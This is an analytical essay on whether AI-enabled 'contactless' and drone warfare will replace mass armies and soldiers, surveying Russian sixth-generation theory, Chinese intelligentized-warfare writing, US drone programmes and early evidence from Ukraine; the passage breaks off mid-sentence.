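# Will AI-driven "contactless" warfare make mass armies and human combatants obsolete?

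## What is "contactless" war, and what did its theorists say would become obsolete?

Contactless war (in Russian, *beskontaktnaya voina*) is war that one side wins from a distance with precision weapons, without its ground forces meeting the enemy's. The term comes from Vladimir Slipchenko (1935–2005), a Russian major general who thought that such wars would leave large ground armies with almost nothing to do. Chinese and American writers have made related predictions, and cheap drones, ground robots and software that can recognize a target have revived the question of whether machines will make mass armies and human combatants obsolete. A mass army relies on large numbers of soldiers, usually conscripted or mobilized, and on replacing the ones it loses.

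The question combines three claims: that people leave the line of contact, where opposing ground forces face each other; that armies need fewer people in total; and that machines can take and hold ground without soldiers. A war can support one of these claims and refute another. An army that steers its drones from cellars well behind the front has moved people out of contact, but it still needs pilots, mechanics, drivers and guards, and may be as large as before. A state that bombs another from a thousand kilometres away can win or lose without testing whether machines can hold ground.

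### Six generations of war

Slipchenko served in Soviet air defence and later ran research at the General Staff Academy in Moscow. *Russian Sixth Generation Warfare and Recent Developments* (Kipp, 2012) traces Slipchenko's theory through three of his books. In *War of the Future* (1999), he saw the 1991 Gulf War as an early sign of "sixth-generation" war, fought with conventional precision weapons and information systems. He thought nobody had yet seen its full implications. In *Contactless Wars* (2001), he called fighting without contact the best form of such a war. By *Wars of a New Generation* (2004), he had made it part of the definition and was demanding that Russia rebuild its armed forces to match.

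The "generations" are stages in a history of warfare that runs from antiquity to the present. Bukkvoll (2011), in *Iron Cannot Fight*, a study of Russian military theory, tabulated them from the 2004 book:

| Generation | Period | How the sides fought | What the attacker sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 BC to AD 900 | Hand to hand, with simple arms | To destroy the enemy and take his weapons |
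| Second | 900 to 1700 | Firearms at some distance, sea battles near the coast | To destroy the enemy and take his territory |
| Third | 1700 to 1800 | More firepower and precision, trenches, battles on the oceans | To destroy the enemy, his economy and his political system |
| Fourth | 1800 to 1945 | Automatic weapons, tanks, aircraft | To destroy the enemy's forces, economy and political system |
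| Fifth | 1945 to 1990 | Nuclear weapons and the balance of terror | Nothing that nuclear weapons could achieve |
| Sixth | From 1990 | Precision weapons and defences against them, information and electronic warfare | To destroy the enemy's economy from a distance |

This is rough as history, since no European army had a gun in 900. The unifying idea is distance. Vuković (2026) points out in *A Contribution to Defining the Twelve-Day Israeli–Iranian War of 2025* that each generation puts more space between the two sides while they fight. American writers have their own "fourth-generation warfare", a 1989 label for small mobile forces and a blurred line between soldier and civilian. It is unrelated to Slipchenko's fourth generation, which is the warfare of 1939–45, with its huge land armies.

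Nuclear war does not fit this pattern. Slipchenko thought nuclear missiles were useless because they can strike a whole country at once, and a war that ends all politics cannot serve any political aim. He saw precision conventional weapons as a way out of the superpowers' nuclear stalemate. They could come close to nuclear effects against chosen targets without the ecological ruin, and an enemy would take the threat more seriously because a government might really use them. He expected nuclear arms to fade slowly, but in the early 1990s he still advised against scrapping them, partly because a sixth-generation force might face an opponent willing to use nuclear weapons. That is a large exception for a general theory of future war, since it covers most of the states that Russia or the United States might seriously fear.

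The Gulf War persuaded Slipchenko that the change had begun. He recalled television footage of one cruise missile knocking a hole in the wall of an Iraqi power station and a second flying in through it. In his view, Iraq had armed itself thoroughly for a fourth-generation war but faced an opponent already fighting something close to a sixth-generation one. Coalition aircraft operated alone for more than a month before a ground offensive that took four days. Slipchenko concluded that air power had decided the war, though the same timeline could also mean that ground troops were still needed to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after a month of bombing.

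Slipchenko found a purer example in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia into concessions without sending in ground troops during the war. He believed that the United States had fought this war only to try out its new weapons. *Wojna przyszłości — wojną niekontaktową* (Sołkiewicz, 2009), a Polish survey of Russian views, described other specialists who studied Iraq, Yugoslavia and Afghanistan as proving grounds for precision strike. Vuković objects that Slipchenko based a universal recipe on an easy case. Yugoslavia was small, weakly defended and fairly urban, and its people depended on electricity and fuel.

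### From reconnaissance to surrender

Slipchenko described the mechanism at length in another book, *Wars of the Sixth Generation* (2002), which Vuković goes through with page references.

A contactless war starts with sensors in space, in the air and at sea, which track the enemy continuously and send coordinates to the weapons. People are no longer part of the chain from reconnaissance through target designation to the strike, which is as close as the theory comes to artificial intelligence. An electronic warfare operation begins jamming the enemy's radar and communications hours or days before the first missile and continues until the ceasefire. The first wave of strikes targets the air defences. Slipchenko thought that by 2015–2020 a capable state might commit several tens of thousands of precision unmanned systems to that task alone. He meant long-range machines with heavy warheads,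 not the small drones that Russia and Ukraine now build by the million.

The opening blow also includes strikes on headquarters. If they succeed, an army organized on old lines loses its command and then its will to fight, without having fought anyone. The attacker then concentrates on the economy. Slipchenko's targets include power supply, refineries and fuel stores, pipelines, arms factories, broadcasting, airfields and centres of government. Soldiers are not a priority. In his words, "victory can be achieved only through the destruction of the enemy's economy". He argued that an army with no economy behind it falls apart, the population most likely throws out its government, and the attacker doesn't have to occupy the country. He expected such an offensive to last up to 30 days in 2010–2015 and up to 90 days after 2030–2040.

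Slipchenko predicted that land operations would disappear or at least become short, and that tanks and artillery would become redundant. He thought no one would ever again consider attacking Russia over land. Whatever remained of the army would support the air force, a reversal of their traditional roles. He wanted Russia to reorganize all its forces into "strategic attack forces" and "strategic defence forces". Bukkvoll reports that he also wanted to abolish the army as a separate service and hand border control and small local conflicts to interior and border troops.

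He claimed outright that people would leave the line of contact, and he concluded that armies would need far fewer of them. He made no claim about machines that take and hold ground, because in his theory nobody needs to hold it. The theory therefore depends on its last step, in which a ruined economy brings down a government. That step is political, and better sensors don't make it any more reliable. Vuković finds the theory similar to that of Giulio Douhet, the Italian who argued between the world wars that a country beaten in the air would have to accept whatever terms the victor dictated.

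### Ogarkov, the Pentagon and the promise of a smaller army

Slipchenko was working with an older Soviet idea. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026), Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, had concluded that surveillance and long-range strike were now good enough to make concentrations of ground troops obsolete. Tactical nuclear weapons had already made it dangerous to mass troops, and conventional weapons were about to do the same. Ogarkov's claim was much narrower than Slipchenko's because it concerned only the concentration of troops. An army that has to spread out still needs troops, and may need more of them to cover the same front.

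Soviet officers called the wider change a "military-technical revolution", a phrase that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Russian Military’s Strategy for “Sixth Generation” Warfare* (1994) traces to the early 1980s. They were impressed mostly by Western technology, especially the computers and precision weapons that the Americans were building without much theory of their combined effect. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, had been reading Soviet military journals, and in 1992 he began to circulate their ideas inside the American military. In the United States the ideas became known as the revolution in military affairs, or RMA, meaning a sharp change in how wars are fought when new technology is combined with new concepts and organization.

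The Russian definition was just as demanding. According to *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, Russian experts held that no such revolution has occurred unless the strategy of war as a whole changes. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote an early assessment of the subject for Marshall's office, also argued that new equipment was not enough. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, promoted the idea more enthusiastically. His "system of systems" would link sensors, communications and precision weapons so that American commanders could see most of what mattered on a large battlefield and hit it quickly. A force that can do this needs fewer troops for a given task, and the money saved can buy more sensors. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary from 2001, pursued much the same programme under the name "transformation".

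The Americans promised smaller armies but, unlike Slipchenko, still expected to send one. Doubts came early. One issue of the Russian journal Otechestvennye Zapiski (2002) carried an article by Rumsfeld and Slipchenko's forecast that contactless war might be real by 2010–2015. In the same issue, Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College (a different Owens) criticized the Pentagon's faith in technology, and Yaroslav Dobroliubov warned that war would remain bloody.

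The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq seemed at first to vindicate the theorists. In late 2001 the Taliban government fell to American bombing, small teams of special forces, and Afghan militias who served as the infantry. In 2003 a force much smaller than the coalition of 1991 reached Baghdad in three weeks. The Pentagon announced a revolution in military affairs, but Stephen Biddle was among the scholars who thought its enthusiasts had misread both campaigns. Russian generals mostly ignored the American campaign. Golts (2003), in *Warfare Against the Rules*, thought this was because an unbiased look at it would have called into question Russia's whole plan for its own forces.

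During the occupations that followed, the United States had to send reinforcements to Iraq in 2007 and to Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, and the Taliban still retook Kabul in 2021. For Vuković, Iraq counts against Slipchenko's argument in two ways. First, the Americans went back to a land war with substantial forces, which Slipchenko had declared to be dying. Second, intermittent air strikes between 1991 and 2003 failed to bring down Saddam Hussein, whose government fell only when foreign troops entered Baghdad. The American version of the argument holds up somewhat better. A smaller force did beat the Iraqi army, but it could not then run the country, and the reduction in troops lasted only about as long as the invasion.

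### What other Russian officers made of it

Makhmut Gareev (1923–2019), an army general who headed Russia's Academy of Military Sciences, was Slipchenko's superior there and, by Slipchenko's account, his teacher. In 2005 the two published their disagreement as a book, *Future War*. Gareev argued that the Russian military school, unlike the American, looks to "great moral power" as the decisive advantage. He thought each country's way of fighting grew out of its history and could not be replaced at will. He wanted new technology to supplement trained troops and traditional operations without ever coming at their expense.

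In a 2010 book, Gareev called precision weapons the decisive weapons of a war between modern states, but he placed their use in its opening stage. Airmobile and special forces would follow the strikes, and then the regular army would move in. Slipchenko thought the war would begin and end with the strikes. The two men roughly agreed about the first month of such a war but disagreed about what would happen after it.

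Slipchenko's critics also argued that the shield he wanted was unachievable, because Russia is too big for air defences to cover even most of its vulnerable civilian targets, and that the United States was unlikely to attack a nuclear power with conventional missiles. The second objection is stronger, though Bukkvoll noticed that many Russian officers did not feel entirely protected by their nuclear weapons.

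Most of the Russian military sided with Gareev, whose camp Bukkvoll calls the traditionalists. The General Staff's journal, *Voennaia mysl* (Military Thought), had published six articles by Gareev since 1999 and none by Slipchenko. Bukkvoll gives reasons that are only partly intellectual: officers with fewer men to command might lose their jobs, and the traditionalists had spent their formative years in a Soviet military that rarely had to choose between men and machines because it got both.

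A middle group, the "modernists", did accept a choice between size and equipment. Aleksei Arbatov, a defence specialist and former member of parliament, proposed cutting the armed forces from one million to between 500,000 and 600,000 and raising military spending to 3.5 percent of GDP to pay for better equipment. This was a modest version of the claim that mass armies would become obsolete, and it did not assume that soldiers would leave the battlefield. The reforms that began in 2008 went partly in this direction. They broke up the Soviet mobilization system and cut the officer corps, but the government kept the target of a million men.

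Slipchenko's vocabulary caught on more than his proposals did. In 2008 General Nikolai Makarov, then Chief of the General Staff, wrote that in sixth-generation war neither nuclear weapons nor people would do most of the fighting. The military reform was supposed to cut the number of officers from about 350,000 to 150,000. But in early 2011 the ministry announced 70,000 new officer posts, all in air and space defence, the branch that would have to stop a contactless attack. Preparing for contactless war still required many people, at least for the defender.

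Colonel Sergei Chekinov, head of the General Staff's Centre for Military-Strategic Studies, agreed with much of Slipchenko's reading of the 1991 Gulf War. He said in 2010 that it had changed war fundamentally by showing that a technologically superior country can nullify a larger force. In *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War*, Chekinov and Bogdanov (2013) kept high technology and information superiority at the centre and gave psychological warfare a large place beside them, but they did not adopt the idea of a battlefield without troops. Their new-generation war opens as Slipchenko's does, but it also needs mobile joint forces and what they call reconnaissance and subversive operations, carried out by people inside the enemy's country. It ends, much as in Gareev's account, with ground troops clearing out the last resistance.

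McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, notes that Russian planners, unlike Western ones, never stopped preparing for large wars between states. The war in Ukraine is such a war, and Vuković remarks that more than three years of grinding land operations there have refuted the prediction that ground forces would wither away. Coutinho (2025), in *A evolução da guerra moderna segundo Slipchenko*, compared the same forecasts with the war and found that the infantry's role was still crucial. The technological half of the argument still has strong support in Moscow, however. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former Chief of the General Staff, and Pukhov (2025) write in *The Digital War Is the New Reality* of a "drone revolution" in which the means of attack keep developing faster than the means of defence.

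### The twelve-day war of June 2025

The theory of contactless war should be most likely to hold between two well-armed states whose ground forces cannot reach each other. Israel and Iran are about a thousand kilometres apart and share no border. From 13 to 24 June 2025 they fought with aircraft, missiles, drones and air defences. Iran had about 500,000 ground troops, including those of the Revolutionary Guard, and Israel had 126,000, plus about 400,000 reservists. Vuković found no evidence that either side's land forces had fired a tank or howitzer shell at the other.

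Strikes from a distance achieved a great deal. On the first day, about 200 Israeli aircraft hit roughly a hundred targets and killed, among others, the chief of Iran's general staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. Iran did not respond for six hours. By the end, Israel had struck more than 900 targets and controlled the air over western Iran, including Tehran. The targets included refineries, the South Pars gas field, missile stores, command posts and the state television building, and Vuković found that they matched Slipchenko's 2002 list almost item by item. Near the end, American bombers dropped fourteen bunker-busting bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz.

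The political collapse did not happen. Vuković found no attempted coup, no senior official who fled and no unit that refused orders. After the first shock, Iran fired back, launching between 500 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than a thousand drones over the whole war. The bombing also did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, which was why Israel had gone to war. American officials said the strikes on the nuclear sites had been destructive, but a number of researchers doubted it.

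Slipchenko's defenders can fairly reply that the war against Iran was short and had limited aims, while he had imagined a campaign of a month or more with tens of thousands of precision systems. But twelve days of fighting had already depleted stocks heavily. According to CNN figures that Vuković cites, American forces used about a quarter of their interceptors for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, while the share of Iranian missiles that got through rose from 8 percent in the first week to 25 percent on the last day. Vuković doubts that any state can afford both the most advanced weapons and enough of them for the long campaign that the theory requires.

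The war was also less contactless than it looked. Before the aircraft arrived, Israeli agents and commandos inside Iran attacked air defences and missile launchers at close range, using small drones they had smuggled in and, in some cases, assembled there. Iran launched about half the missiles it had planned to. Vuković thinks the air force could not have hit 900 targets so quickly without these attacks. *Wars of the Sixth Generation* doesn't discuss sabotage, whereas Chekinov and Bogdanov had allowed for it. Vuković also counts the Israeli pilots over Tehran as evidence against the theory. That seems a weaker point, because Slipchenko had written in the 1990s that piloted aircraft would still fly against a weaker enemy once the attacker had won control of the air. Vuković concludes that the war was a mixture of fourth- and sixth-generation warfare.

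Geography was the main thing keeping the Israeli and Iranian armies apart, as it would have been in 1960, because Syria, Jordan and Iraq lay between them. Neither government tried to take ground, so the war did not test what that would have required. While its aircraft were over Iran, Israel was also fighting in Gaza with infantry, tanks and tens of thousands of reservists, against an enemy about an hour's drive from Tel Aviv.

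## Why do Chinese strategists and American advocates expect machines to replace soldiers?

Slipchenko's theory did not require machines that take ground. Many officers and researchers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have gone further, predicting over the past decade that unmanned systems will do most of the fighting at the front, on land as well as in the air, while people direct them from the rear. They call this coming stage intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), meaning war that relies on AI and autonomous systems. By contrast, the best-known American advocates of cheap autonomous weapons mostly want to stop depending on a few very expensive ships and aircraft.

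### The third stage

The Chinese scheme, like Slipchenko's, is a sequence of stages, but it has fewer of them. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper, how each stage builds on the one before. Mechanization gives an army modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects those weapons so that they produce data and commanders can coordinate them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, which by then is more than people can handle, and to automate the weapons. Xi Jinping combined the three terms into a formula in 2020, with the aim of building a world-class military by the middle of the century.

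In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had run informatization for the General Staff, described China's "information revolution" as moving from digital equipment to networks and then to intelligence. In *数字化* ("Digitalization"), published in The Strategy Bridge in 2017, the analyst Elsa Kania thought that the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol had impressed the PLA more than any war. Military workshops on machine command followed the match. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, whose job as director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission was to promote new technology, was soon warning that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

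Xi called for faster "military intelligentization" in October 2017, and the 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon", but there was no agreed definition of it. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), found that some Chinese writers saw it as a complete break with the past, while others saw a more advanced kind of networked war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle position, arguing that AI might change war as much as nuclear weapons had, depending on how AI itself developed. The disagreement matters because if AI remains an assistant, armies will reorganize around it slowly and keep most of their soldiers.

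### Speed, numbers and expendability

One argument is that machines can make decisions faster than people. Dong Jianmin argued in a Chinese defence newspaper that battles change too quickly for commanders to follow, so decisions that rely on commanders alone come too late. Others cite the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American colonel John Boyd. They argue that whoever completes the cycle faster keeps the initiative, and that a computer completes it in a fraction of a second.

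Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, would give AI command authority in tactical actions such as air defence, missile defence and the defence of computer networks. In planning a campaign, officers would hand part of the work to AI. Humans would keep decisions on when to start or end the fighting, and on weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The tactical examples all involve threats that arrive in seconds, whereas faster decisions would help a platoon holding a village for three weeks only now and then.

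The second reason is that unmanned machines can fight in swarms, large groups that coordinate with one another. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, expected 3D printing to make such machines cheap enough to attack in hundreds or thousands. Chai Shan wrote in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, that a swarm costs less than the air-to-ground missiles it replaces, can finish the job even after losing some of its members, and is hard to destroy because it is spread out.

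Contributors to the same newspaper used Lanchester's square law, which comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in an article on 17 March 2026 that McCauley (2026) summarized for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. Suppose that two forces of size R and B fight, and that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each unit in the first force destroys enemies at a rate r, and each unit in the second does so at a rate b. Then R shrinks at the rate bB, B shrinks at the rate rR, and the side with the larger of rR² and bB² wins. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs units that destroy enemies nine times as fast to break even.

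That is a strong argument for cheap drones if everyone in the fight can reach everyone else, as the law assumes. If jamming, distance or bad weather keeps most of the swarm out of the fight, the squared effect of numbers disappears, along with much of the advantage. The proposed swarms therefore rely on interconnected, intelligent systems, and on factories and supply lines that can keep replacing lost drones.

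The remaining argument is that machines can spare soldiers' lives. Machines don't tire or panic, and Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng pointed out in 2019 that they can work in places with no oxygen or with dangerous radiation. They can also take risks that a commander would hesitate to order a person to take. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a survey for the American research organization CNA, found several Chinese writers who worried that robots would make war more likely by reducing its casualties and expense. Others expected AI weapons to be so destructive that governments would hold back.

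### Behind the machines or beside them

Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, more than two thirds of them in *PLA Daily*. The writers agreed that AI and autonomy would reduce the need for people on the battlefield, but disagreed about how much authority people would keep. Thirty-four articles mentioned teams of humans and machines, and most writers expected humans to stay in command, especially of strategy. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely.

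Li Fenglei and colleagues gave the clearest account of soldiers leaving the front. In "machine-led warfare", people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign, while machines do the tactical fighting. Li worked at a research institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker that stood to gain if he was right. He Lei likewise expected machines to take over wherever they could, with people behind the scenes as commanders and staff officers. Li Minghai of the National Defense University drew the strongest conclusion from AlphaGo, expecting neural networks eventually to make strategic decisions without human involvement.

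Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao, however, described a partnership in which unmanned forces would be the main actors. These forces would sometimes work alone but often fight alongside manned units, each covering the other's weaknesses. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces called humans the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". One article in CNA's sample, whose title said that intelligent warfare would not let people walk away, warned that complete autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

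The claim that people will leave the line of contact has broad support in this literature, although mixed teams would keep some of them there. The claim that armies will need fewer people gets much less attention. Some writers expected smaller units to achieve what larger ones used to, but that doesn't mean the army as a whole would be smaller. These writers mostly assume that machines can hold ground by themselves.

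Many of the writers had learned from Marx and Mao that people decide wars, and some cited the PLA's history of beating stronger enemies through cunning and nerve. Such an army would find it awkward to announce that courage and political conviction no longer mattered. But Kania also saw a reason the PLA might favor machines. Its senior commanders like to control everything themselves and don't much trust their subordinates, so a machine that carries out orders exactly might suit them well.

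All of this is opinion, and some of it is extravagant. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, by Ben Noon and Chris Bassler, cites an author who expected *Star Wars* to become a reality. Noon and Bassler also found PLA theorists who thought autonomous systems would gradually replace front-line troops, but warned that such writings carry no official authority.

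### What the newer writing adds

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The focus had become more practical. Writers discussed using AI to speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and in warehouses, transport and repairs. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District promised "instant kills". Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, hoped that AI would put China a generation ahead of developed countries' armed forces. In 2020 she had co-written an article about how intelligentized war would leave some things unchanged, mainly the role of people.

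Supporters of unmanned combat had also become more specific about how machines would act without operators. In the navy's newspaper, Zhao and Su (2024) argued in *Dominating the Battlefield* that remotely controlled machines adapt badly and can attack only fixed or slow targets. Intelligent machines, they wrote, could wait over an area and strike as soon as a target appeared, on authority a commander had granted in advance. Zhao Xiangang had written about partnership in 2019, but in the 2024 article the commander may not be watching when the machine strikes.

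In the same newspaper series, Zhang Long warned about what AI "cannot" do, opposing both contempt for military AI and belief in its omnipotence. He expected unmanned swarms and mixed formations to become the main way of fighting, but wrote that officers, soldiers and ordinary people would still decide a war's outcome. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), *PLA Daily* wrote on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI works within limits set by its algorithms and often lacks originality, and that it preferred to have humans plan and AI execute.

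Some of the doubts are technical. Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers complained of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who didn't understand AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training AI. These writers also worried about hidden "backdoors" in software and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system has selected. They wrote very little about AI acting outside human control or about accidental escalation, which Western writers discuss often.

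A *PLA Daily* commentator was more enthusiastic in April 2026, declaring AI-driven warfare to be at a "turning point" after that year's American and Israeli campaign against Iran, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows strategic value of AI*. The commentator's evidence was that AI had helped at every stage, from analysing intelligence to assessing the damage. But none of those stages is infantry work, so an army could use AI in all of them and still have as many riflemen as before.

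CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) showed drones, robot dogs and unmanned ground vehicles leading an assault in a mock city, with troops taking part. The film comes from a state broadcaster and records a drill rather than combat, but it does show how the PLA wants people to picture an assault, with robots entering first and soldiers going in with them. In July 2026 Xi asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" so that China could "gradually" establish an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). In the same speech he insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, and he set no target for reducing troops.

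### What Chinese analysts took from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave Chinese strategists their first long look at two large armies using drones. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Chinese specialists wrote mostly about reconnaissance and occasional strikes. By 2024 they were studying FPV drones, which are small and which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target, and longer-range attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. Chinese state media described how Russian pilots used one drone to tear open a tank's protective cage and a second to hit the gap. They also followed drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot cut off.

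Several lessons were modest and sensible. Engineers at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute wanted drones that were harder to detect. Fang Gang and colleagues proposed unmanned ground vehicles for carrying supplies under fire. In a late 2025 broadcast carried by Huanqiu, Hong Huajie of the National University of Defense Technology recommended cheaper and better drones, equipment to stop enemy drones, and training against a live opponent. Disagreement remained over whether AI should be the core of the system or an aid to its operators.

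In an article on 25 March 2026, *PLA Daily* acknowledged that jamming had limited drones in Ukraine and that satellite links could fail, but concluded that AI would fix these problems and that the next stage would be AI-driven swarms. In *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War in Washington objected that the war had not shown this. Both sides had experimented with swarms, but simple FPV drones still dominated, and the institute thought that China's earlier investment in swarms was distorting the lesson. Wuthnow's *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* similarly found that many supposed lessons confirmed what the PLA had been considering for years.

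The Chinese argument is hard to disprove because it treats drone successes as support for unmanned war and failures caused by jamming as support for more autonomous drones. It could still be right, since onboard software that works without a radio link would remove a real weakness. But the evidence would have to come from working swarms, and the war in Ukraine has supplied very little of it. The war strengthened the case for unmanned weapons among Chinese strategists but did little to show that those weapons can replace the troops who fight alongside them.

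PLA writers also disagree about which machines they want. An article in *PLA Daily* on 12 March 2026 argued that unmanned warfare isn't necessarily cheaper, citing American drones worth millions of dollars. Five days later the newspaper published an argument for winning by quantity. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起*, an article on the rise of unmanned forces, National Defense University scholars Pei and Shi (2026) expected cheap and expensive drones to advance together. ISW acknowledges that China's approach may prove better than Ukraine's. The PLA has its own reasons for wanting bigger machines, because an invasion of Taiwan would begin with a sea crossing.

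Chinese television showed one of the new systems, Atlas, in March 2026. One launcher carries 48 drones, and one command vehicle can reportedly coordinate 96. According to a Reuters report cited by ISW, China has also turned more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into attack drones. A claim about the large Jiutian drone is harder to believe. Cheung and McReynolds repeat Chinese reports that it released 200 small drones over Syria and kept 95 percent of them in formation despite jamming, but Chinese state media did not announce the Jiutian's first flight until later, in December 2025.

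### The American case is mostly about ships and aircraft

T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University in Washington, made the American argument in a 2014 essay for *War on the Rocks*, which contrasted "small, many, smart" weapons with few and exquisite ones. He argued that a country with a handful of superb aircraft cannot sustain losses, while an opponent with thousands of cheap drones can keep attacking. He was criticizing reliance on costly aircraft and ships and did not propose doing without infantry.

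Christian Brose, who had run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain, expanded the case in *The Kill Chain* (2020). He wanted to replace small numbers of heavily manned machines with large numbers of cheaper, more autonomous ones. Each person would direct many machines, and humans would remain in command. By then Brose was an executive at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and later sold some of them to the programme the Pentagon started on similar reasoning. He therefore had a commercial interest in the remedy he proposed, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

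Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Mark Milley, the retired general who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, came closer to the Chinese position in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They expected autonomous weapons and algorithms to matter more than massed troops, and imagined soldiers watching screens far from the battlefield while AI managed the machines. Milley guessed the same year that robots might make up a quarter to a third of the American military within 10 to 15 years, which would still leave most of it human. Schmidt had founded a drone company that supplies Ukraine, so he had a business interest when he suggested in 2024 that the United States give away its stored tanks and buy drones.

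A few Americans go further. *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that AI will run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles after 2030, and that any country insisting on human control will lose. This is close to Li Minghai's position and has the same weakness. The prediction concerns who gives the orders and leaves open whether machines can replace soldiers in tasks such as searching a basement.

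### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to offset China's advantage in numbers with thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning machines cheap enough to lose many of them. She gave the Pentagon 18 to 24 months, or until August 2025 at the latest. She also said that America still benefited from large, expensive weapons in small numbers. Replicator was to add machines to the existing force, and nobody presented it as a plan to cut the number of soldiers.

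The Pentagon chose systems including the Switchblade 600 (a flying munition that can circle before it attacks), several Anduril drones, and small unmanned boats. A second round, Replicator 2, aimed to counter enemy drones. The first round missed its goal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that some of the systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build for the Pentagon to buy as many as planned. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

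By then the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had started a separate push for very cheap drones, which he wanted units to treat as consumables, like ammunition. In December 2025 the Pentagon set out a plan to spend about $1 billion on hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. The United States has also deployed LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed, which ISW treats as a response to the new economics of air war. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers drew a similar lesson after Iran used cheap unmanned weapons to deplete its opponents' costly interceptors.

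Distance is the obvious difficulty for small drones in the Pacific. A Switchblade 600 drone flies about 40 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Flying farther requires more fuel and a larger airframe, and sinking a ship takes a heavier warhead than killing a tank, so the drone's price approaches that of the missiles it was meant to replace. Advocates reply that short-range weapons could already be on Taiwan when the war starts, and that a Shahed-type drone flies much farther for tens of thousands of dollars. Both replies are reasonable, but the short-range weapons need people on the island to store, launch and protect them, and Shahed-type drones work better against radars and fuel tanks than against warships.

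Production may be a harder problem, because China would also be fielding machines and has more factories to build them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Reps*, the Chinese company DJI has 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones and 90 percent of the American one. Company representatives told the magazine that the United States can't plan on trading drones with China one for one. Larger orders should help American manufacturers, but Lanchester's law favours the side that can put more machines into the fight, and there is no strong reason to expect that to be the United States.

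Replicator also had software problems. The *Journal* reported that officials had struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California in summer 2025, one unmanned boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Advocates can fairly answer that software improves faster than ships. Mandle (2025), writing for the US Army War College, thought that drones might become revolutionary if they became fully autonomous, but that they had not yet made conventional forces obsolete.

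Amos Fox objects to the whole approach. In an article summarized in Small Wars Journal's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), he calls drones and long-range fires another form of "attacks from above" and says armies respond to these by spreading out, digging in or hiding in cities. He concludes that only a land force can defeat another. American commanders in the Pacific don't necessarily disagree. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads them, told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned weapons and make an invader's life miserable for a month, to buy time for the rest of his forces to arrive.

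## Has drone warfare in Ukraine reduced the need for infantry and large armies?

Drones probably cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and people who expect soldiers to disappear from the battlefield usually start their argument there. But the percentages they cite measure different things, and several come from people who want more drones.

### What the casualty shares count

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, gave a careful early estimate of drones' share of equipment losses. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), who was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, estimated their share of casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, another former defence minister, gave the highest share while promoting an "Army of Robots", according to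 Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

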